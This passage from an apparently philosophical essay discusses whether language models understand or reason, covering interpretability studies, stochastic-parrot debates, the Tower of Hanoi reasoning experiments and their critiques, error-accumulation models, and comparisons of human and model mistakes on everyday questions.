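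There is some evidence that language models do more than link one word to the next. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to activate those for Austin, although there was also a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used an intermediate result, Texas, that does not appear in the prompt. A critic can still deny that this is understanding, but not on the grounds that the model only links neighbouring words.

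The second premise is hard to deny. Multiplying 0.3 by 1.7 takes no understanding of Texas, whether a chip or a clerk does it. The argument therefore depends on the third premise.

### Simple steps in the brain

A nerve cell receives signals from other cells and, if their combined effect is strong enough, sends a signal of its own. Real cells are far more complicated than this, but none of them understands English, as the Churchlands said of their own neurons. If the third premise is true and everything that happens in a brain consists of such events in its cells, then no brain understands English either. Anyone who believes that people use their brains to understand English therefore has to reject the third premise, and without that premise the argument about language models fails.

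This use of parity assumes less than the one about the calculator. It requires only that we apply the same principle about simple steps to people and language models. It does not assume that they carry out the same procedure, which nobody has shown. The conclusion leaves open whether a model understands anything.

An objector may say that people differ from machines because fixed laws govern only machines. Turing discussed an argument of this kind in 1950, distinguishing rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct, such as "Stop if you see red lights", are rules people can know about and act on. Laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", are laws of nature applied to a person's body. Turing agreed that no set of rules of conduct covers everything a person might do. But a machine can also obey laws of behaviour without having a rule for every occasion, so the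 objector has to show that people are free of laws of behaviour.

Turing wrote that we could find laws governing what people do only by scientific observation, and that we could never say we had searched enough to conclude that none exist. He did not claim that such laws govern everything people do. His small program at Manchester shows that something can be quite regular without an observer noticing. Since we cannot show that people are free of such laws, we cannot use that freedom to distinguish them from machines.

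### Parts and wholes

The third premise assumes that a whole can have a property only if its parts have it. Philosophers call this assumption the fallacy of composition. A glass of water is liquid although no single molecule in it is, because liquidity depends on how molecules move past one another. Searle used this example to explain how a brain can have thoughts although its cells have none. He rejected computer understanding because a program is purely formal, not because its steps are simple.

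The example also helps show that different descriptions of one thing can all be true. Keller and Eisenmann use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held in 1982 that to understand an information-processing system we have to describe it at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. When Claude answers 95, we can correctly say that it is adding, that it is combining a rough estimate with a last digit, and that currents are flowing through chips. The claim that Claude "is only multiplying numbers" is wrong only if "only" is meant to rule out the other descriptions.

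*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) adds that the mathematical description fails to distinguish cases that people need to distinguish. It applies equally whether a model gives a sensible medical diagnosis or a ludicrous one, so knowing that matrix multiplications produced the answer doesn't help a doctor decide whether to rely on it.

A whole may have a property that its parts lack, but this doesn't show that it does. A wall, for example, is no more alive than its bricks. Payroll software and weather forecasts also consist of simple steps, and hardly anyone thinks that they understand wages or rain. The parity argument answers the objection that simple steps rule out understanding in a language model, but it would answer the same objection about payroll software equally well, so it gives us no reason to think that either understands anything.

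To decide whether a language model understands, we need to know what understanding is and check whether the model has it. If understanding depends only on how a system is organised, as being liquid depends on how molecules are arranged, researchers may be able to find it by tracing features inside the model. If it also requires consciousness or some special power of brain tissue, a model might lack it however it is organised. The fact that a single nerve cell understands nothing doesn't settle which view is right, because both views accept it.

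### Stochastic parrots

The best-known version of the claim that models only predict words comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together forms of words it has seen, using probabilities of how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means involving chance, and "stochastic parrot" later became a slogan for the view that models are trivial. Lin notes that in the paper the phrase was shorthand for a much wider critique, which also covered the scale of the models, the sources of their training data and the harm that human-sounding text can do.

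In December 2022, a few days after his company OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman posted on Twitter, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The following year, Bender told *New York* magazine that this was a very common move. She said that people who want to believe the models are intelligent take themselves as the point of reference, then devalue themselves to match what the model can do.

Altman's joke is a parity argument with an unstated premise. If he meant that people produce sentences the way a language model does, the claim needs evidence, which he did not give, and Bender was right to resist it. He may have meant only that being made of simple, probabilistic processes does not rule out understanding. That is the neutral reply, and one can accept it without devaluing people.

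Neither reading answers the paper's argument. Bender and her colleagues based it on the claim that the training text contains forms without meanings, not on the steps being simple. The library of Thai books illustrates the same claim. Someone could accept everything said about nerve cells and still hold that people, unlike models, learn what words mean from the world and from one another.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

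The dispute has since moved from whether language models can understand anything to what kind of understanding people mean. Queloz and Beckmann place the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) among those who apply words such as "understanding" to models without reservation, and Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna (2025) among those who prefer to speak of statistics and pattern-matching.

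Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who have to rely on a model need some notion of understanding. The doctor in their example may decide to speak only of pattern-matching, but she will still need to separate patterns that follow the causes and symptoms of a disease from patterns that merely follow medical phrases. That distinction brings back the idea of understanding under another name. She can't tell which kind of pattern a model has learned from good test scores alone. One small model classified film reviews well by using the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad reviews, and its verdict often changed when researchers swapped the name.

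On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the internal mechanisms that control its answer match the structure of the subject and apply to that case. For example, Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, were active although the word had not appeared. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which would fit its other candidate diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts or gall bladder.

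The individual mechanisms don't have to be impressive. A pupil whose only method is to add whenever he sees the word "more" probably does not understand the problem. Claude's rough estimate of 92 would be just as inadequate by itself, but it gives the right answer when combined with the last digit. Queloz and Beckmann also warn that a model can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. A pupil who can explain carrying can usually do it, but Claude's explanation doesn't show how Claude adds.

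A sceptic will object that they have defined a kind of reliability and called it understanding. Lin would partly agree. He credits current models with functional understanding in limited areas, meaning that they can use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they understand as humans do, because they have no body, do not keep learning during use and lack a stable inner state. Keller and Eisenmann think it is too early to rule out understanding, and object to treating it as something a system either has at the human level or lacks completely. Rapaport similarly distinguishes minimal from maximal thinking. Lin and the sceptic may agree on what the models can do and disagree mainly about how much of it to call understanding.

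Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain why conversation is a poor guide to whether a model understands. Until recently, almost anything that could hold a varied conversation was a person, so people readily see a mind behind fluent sentences, as they see faces in clouds. Users credited ELIZA, a simple chatbot, with understanding in the 1960s. Cappelen and Dever reply that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with present-day models. Freire and colleagues answer that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. They recommend judging each ability separately, and do not conclude that it is always a mistake to credit a model with understanding.

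Fenoglio bases the case against models on shared human practice, as Shanker did for calculators. On this view, someone who asserts something takes on a commitment that others may challenge, and loses standing if they cannot defend it. A model's sentences count as correct or justified only because people use them, check them and answer for them. Lin mentions a Canadian case that fits this description. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, a tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

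Fenoglio argues that a more capable model would be in the same position, because a community confers this kind of standing and no test of behaviour can detect it. His argument does not mention simple steps, so the reply about nerve cells does not answer it. But people, too, get their standing only from others, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could confer it on a machine.

Standing and understanding also probably don't always go together. A court will not hold a seven-year-old to a contract to swap her bicycle for a kite, although she may understand what she agreed to. Fenoglio could answer that she already belongs to a less formal practice, since her friends will remember if she keeps both. In the chatbot's case, the airline had to pay, and the chatbot had no such friendships to lose.

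## What tests show when people and language models do the same tasks

Calculators and conventional programs follow procedures almost perfectly, but sceptics have objected that a machine that only carries out steps need not be thinking. Language models follow long procedures unreliably, and some critics argue that a system that loses its place in a simple routine cannot really be reasoning. These objections are consistent if a thinker must both understand a procedure and be able to keep to it. But people lose their place too, so we can learn little from a model's mistakes until we compare them with our own.

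### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested language models on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. The most discussed was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

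Two discs take three moves. The small disc goes to the middle peg, the large one to the third peg, and the small one on top of it. With three discs, the player uses three moves to move the upper two to the middle peg, one to move the largest to the third peg, and three more to move the other two on top of it, for a total of seven. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so a stack of n discs needs at least 2^n − 1 moves. Five discs need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

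The models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which write a reasoning trace before they answer, had to list every move. Each model tried each size of puzzle 25 times, and a program checked every move. Claude almost always solved the puzzle with five discs. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, and beyond that they almost never succeeded. Near this point they also began to write shorter traces, although they were still well below their length limit.

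Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method into the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same thing happened with a second puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap places by sliding and jumping. Finding a method should be harder than applying one, so the researchers took this as evidence that the models have trouble following logical steps.

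### How small errors add up

A model can fail at a long puzzle even if it is very good at each move. Suppose it has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each move right, whatever moves came before. Its chance of getting 31 moves right is 0.999 to the power of 31, or 97 per cent. The chance falls to 77 per cent for 255 moves and about 36 per cent for 1,023. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, the chance for 255 moves is 8 per cent.

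This explains why long puzzles are hard, but it does not fit the results very well. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40. If every move carried the same risk and half of all attempts went wrong within 40 moves, about 42 per cent would go wrong within 31. But Claude hardly ever failed the puzzle that needs 31 moves.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that fits better. At each step of a task like this, a model needs to attend to only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. They propose that it also attends slightly to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting small errors build up as the text gets longer until they cross a threshold and the model produces a wrong token.

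Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One, r, measures the noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. If q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)), where c is the length of the task. The table compares this formula with one that assumes a constant risk of error per move, using invented figures that make both curves pass through 50 per cent at 255 moves.

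| Moves | Accuracy with a constant risk | Accuracy with errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 92% | almost 100% |
| 127 | 71% | 94% |
| 255 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,023 | 6% | 4% |

In the right-hand column, accuracy stays close to perfect and then falls steeply. Such a fall can look like a sudden breakdown in reasoning, but here the process is the same throughout.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the idea on two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models and on DeepSeek-R1. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind.) For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves with ten discs and labelled the discs in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. They also supplied a method that needs no planning. When the number of the move is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disc to move. Move 4, for example, is 100 in binary, so the third-smallest disc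 moves. Accuracy collapsed as Shojaee and colleagues had found, and the formula fitted the results.

A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves, so the fit alone is only modest evidence. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked when the prompt forced the model to use one particular method. A test on multiplication is more persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weaker model, did better when it had to label every digit with its place in the number than Gemini 2.5 Pro did without labels. Squared paper helps a clerk in a similar way by keeping his digits in their columns.

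If errors build up in this way, that would explain why supplying the method made no difference. Someone who loses count while dealing out a thousand cards already knows how to count, so explaining it again won't help. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out one source of error, the random draw that usually picks each token. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always took the most likely token, and even did slightly worse. But Raju and Netrapalli are concerned with errors in the scores that the model computes before any draw.

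### Whether the test was fair

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blames the design of the tests for most of the failures. He acknowledges that Claude Opus, a language model, wrote most of the comment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismisses it as an "error-ridden joke". Readers can check Lawsen's main objections for themselves, regardless of who wrote them.

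Critics are plainly right that another of Apple's tests, a river-crossing puzzle, marked models down for not solving impossible cases. In the puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together. The original tests included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these cases, but they point out that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, a case that can be solved in 11 moves.

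Lawsen also argues that the models had too little space. He estimates that each move takes ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a twelve-disc puzzle but not for the 8,191 moves of a thirteen-disc one. He concedes that accuracy collapsed on puzzles well below that size, and suggests that the models cut their lists short unnecessarily. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would not explain the errors that Shojaee and colleagues describe, which appeared long before the end of the lists.

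Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs. He reports very high accuracy, though from few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the models' training text, and they cite the Chinese room to argue that one can use a tool well without understanding the problem. They are right that writing out a familiar program is a different task from carrying it out. But that difference also counts against taking the failed lists as proof that a model has no grasp of the method. Many programmers could write the program and would still make mistakes listing its 32,767 moves by hand.

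### Whether people would do any better

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus welcomed Apple's results but admitted that the argument has a weakness, because many people also make mistakes with eight discs. Neither he nor Shojaee and colleagues gave people the same test, so we do not know how many would list 255 moves correctly.

Marcus answers that we invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably. He wants artificial intelligence to combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability, and doesn't want a system that forgets to carry the one just because people sometimes do. That is a good reason to want better machines, but it has no bearing on whether the present ones think, because a person can make the same mistake while thinking hard.

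He also argues that people usually fail for lack of memory, which a machine with gigabytes of storage has in abundance. But the model must also find the relevant earlier moves among thousands of similar tokens, and Raju and Netrapalli attribute the failures to this step. A clerk can make the same kind of error by reading the wrong line, even with all his intermediate results on paper.

Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's two lead authors, gave a different answer in a message that Marcus quotes. He said he and his coauthors never argued that models have limits and people don't. They based their conclusion on what the models wrote while working, which he thinks shows that "their process is not logical and intelligent".

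This reply is better because it concerns how the models fail, not how often, and there is some evidence for it. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve, although the method is the same. In the river puzzle it went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web and so seldom appeared in the models' training data. On easy puzzles, the models often found the right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones.

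A person or model that had fully grasped a method should not depend so much on having seen the puzzle before. Mirzadeh's reply therefore distinguishes models from people only if people apply what they know regardless of how familiar the problem is.

### A million moves without a mistake

A single wrong move ruins a solution, so a small gain in accuracy per move lets a model complete much longer solutions. If the risk of error is the same at every move, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 moves. At 99.9 per cent it has an even chance of completing about 693, and at 99.99 per cent about 6,900. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies of long tasks, which found this potential for improvement but also found that models still fail at tasks with many steps, even when given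 a correct plan.

Meyerson and colleagues got around the weakness without a better model. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They found relatively small models without reasoning traces were good enough.

MAKER splits the task into single moves and gives a model only the information needed for each one, so there is no long record of earlier moves to cause errors. It repeats the same question until one answer leads every other by a fixed number of votes, k. It also discards answers with warning signs such as a faulty format, because an answer in the wrong format is more likely to contain a wrong move.

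Voting can greatly reduce errors. Suppose the model answers repeatedly until one answer leads by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree, the right answer wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). For the model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, with a required lead of three votes, the wrong move wins about once in a billion moves, and the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is 99.9 per cent. This assumes that the votes are independent. If the model made the same mistake every time it was given a particular position, voting would not correct it.

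MAKER resembles Prony's workforce, which did its sums in duplicate, and Turing's clerk, who kept notes between sittings. Its success shows that models that cannot produce a long solution in one go may still be able to do every step of it. That success is poor evidence that they understand the puzzle, since each call to a model deals with at most one move. Meyerson and colleagues leave it to philosophers to decide whether any of this is "thinking".

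Researchers still use the puzzle in this way. One prompt in *LEAD* (2026) gives a model an intermediate position and states that the model need not solve the whole puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and Raju and Netrapalli tested models from 2025. Companies have since released much more capable models, so neither study shows how many discs a current one could manage.

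### Everyday questions that people and models get wrong

To find out whether people reason more consistently than models, we need to give both the same questions. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) did this in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, using 433 short questions about everyday situations. One question asks whether "North of" or "South of" fills the blank: "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is BLANK Ali." The answer is "North of", because turning around changes what Ali faces but not where he is.

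The researchers recruited people online in January 2025 and excluded those who failed attention checks or answered too fast. The remaining 142 answered 55 questions each and got 71 per cent right on average, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They got 58 per cent right on compass questions about nearby objects and 64 per cent on those about distant things such as cities, though distance does not affect the correct answer.

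Changing one word could have a large effect on people's answers. Nearly everyone knew that soup on a stove gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove, but many people said the same about soup on the table. In a further set of questions, 79 per cent correctly said that coffee on a table would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent said so about stew.

Studdiford and Lupyan put the same questions to 46 language models, and many of the models made the same mistakes as people. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model from Google, matched people's answers best. Across the types of question, its results correlated with people's at 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It answered only 61 per cent of the questions correctly.

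Inattention does not seem to explain the human errors. The researchers tested a second group of 70 people and later repeated questions that they had got wrong. The researchers estimated that a wrong first answer made a wrong second answer 3.8 times as likely. The paper mentions repeating only these questions, so the basis for the comparison is unclear. People also wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

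Some of these answers may be sensible guesses about what the writer meant, not mistakes. Readers expect every sentence of a story to matter, so when a story about soup mentions a stove, they may suppose that the stove heats the soup. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge some ambiguity, and asked only which answer was more likely. This explanation works less well for the painting, because no plausible extra detail would put it south of Ali.

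The best models gave fewer wrong answers than people did. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 87 per cent, but both resembled people less closely than Gemma-4-12b did. DeepSeek-R1 still resembled people in that it tended to write longer reasoning traces for the questions they found harder.

### Switching off parts of a model

Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, so Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models. They studied attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier tokens into later ones. (The paper also loosely calls them neurons.)

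For each question, the researchers wrote three versions that changed a relation, such as replacing "North" with "South", and so changed the right answer. They wrote three more that changed an object, such as replacing "painting" with "mountain", which should not affect the answer. They took an attention head's activity during one of the altered questions, inserted it while the model was processing the original, and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers shifted. Some heads responded mainly to the relation and others mainly to the objects.

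Next they removed the heads that responded to particular objects, and the model's answers quickly became less like people's. Removing the heads that responded to relations had much less effect, even less than removing heads at random. They found the same pattern on average across the 15 models that best matched people. The models represented the abstract relations, but their similarity to people depended mostly on the content of each question.

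Studdiford and Lupyan call this pattern matching, but they don't mean it as a criticism. Everyday problems rarely have a clear structure, so knowledge of stoves and stews usually helps more than an abstract rule. Their results partly support this. Switching off the heads that responded to content reduced the models' accuracy more than the other removals did, so these heads help produce right answers as well as wrong ones. Some of the lost likeness to people may therefore reflect a general loss of ability.

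The experiments do not show how people reach their answers, because nobody can switch off parts of a person's brain in this way. Studdiford and Lupyan infer that people also match patterns, since the heads that respond to content help predict human answers. But models learn from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up people's habitual answers, including odd mistakes, without acquiring the process that produced them.

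### Competence and performance

When a good clerk with a fever adds up a column wrongly, nobody concludes that he can't add. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a person is able to do, from performance, what he does on a particular occasion. It would be unfair to attribute people's mistakes to performance and a model's mistakes to a lack of competence without further evidence.

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that the human mistakes are too consistent to be momentary lapses. That is probably right, but people can be consistently wrong about something they are able to work out. In the reverse of the soup question, people had to say where the soup was if it got colder after Ali turned on the stove, and most chose the table. So they knew that a stove does not heat soup on a table, but did not use this knowledge when predicting what would happen. Studdiford and Lupyan add that someone who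 makes such a mistake can also stop and notice it. The same may be true of the adults in Lupyan's earlier study who called 798 odd while knowing the rule for even numbers.

One way to look for competence behind a mistake is to see whether help removes it. Pencil and paper help people with long sums, and single moves and labelled digits helped the models. Keller and Eisenmann describe a similar case from research on whether models can track what other people believe. In the test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 answered correctly, but it failed to adjust when the bag was transparent. In later research, many mistakes of this kind disappeared when researchers stated explicitly in the question that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag.

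Help can also hide a lack of competence if it gives the answer away. Telling a model that someone can see the popcorn leaves it little to work out. Right answers need as much care as wrong ones, because a model may pass a children's test of some ability from memory. GPT-4 matched people on several published tests about beliefs, but those tests had probably been in its training text. On a newly written set, it scored about ten percentage points lower than people did.

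### What shared mistakes can show

An irrelevant word can change language models' answers, and it also changed people's answers. Hauser insisted, about calculators, that anyone who proposes a test of thinking must apply it to people too. A critic who concludes from the effect of an irrelevant word that language models do not reason would therefore have to conclude the same about people or give up the argument. The same applies to an argument based on failure at eight discs, if as many people fail as Marcus supposes.

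The critic could instead make a narrower claim, that a model which says the stew gets warmer was not reasoning when it answered. This may well be true, but it may also be true of nearly everyone who answered the question. Even if it is, we couldn't infer from it how the model or the person handles other questions.

Shared mistakes are weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion. A person and a model can make the same mistake by following different steps, just as Claude and a clerk can add 36 and 59 differently and both get the right answer. Even shared steps would not convince someone who believes that understanding requires consciousness that the model understands.

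Thinking also doesn't require making the mistakes people make. If human-like errors were the evidence for thought, the evidence would be stronger for Gemma-4-12b than for DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 answered far more of the everyday questions correctly.
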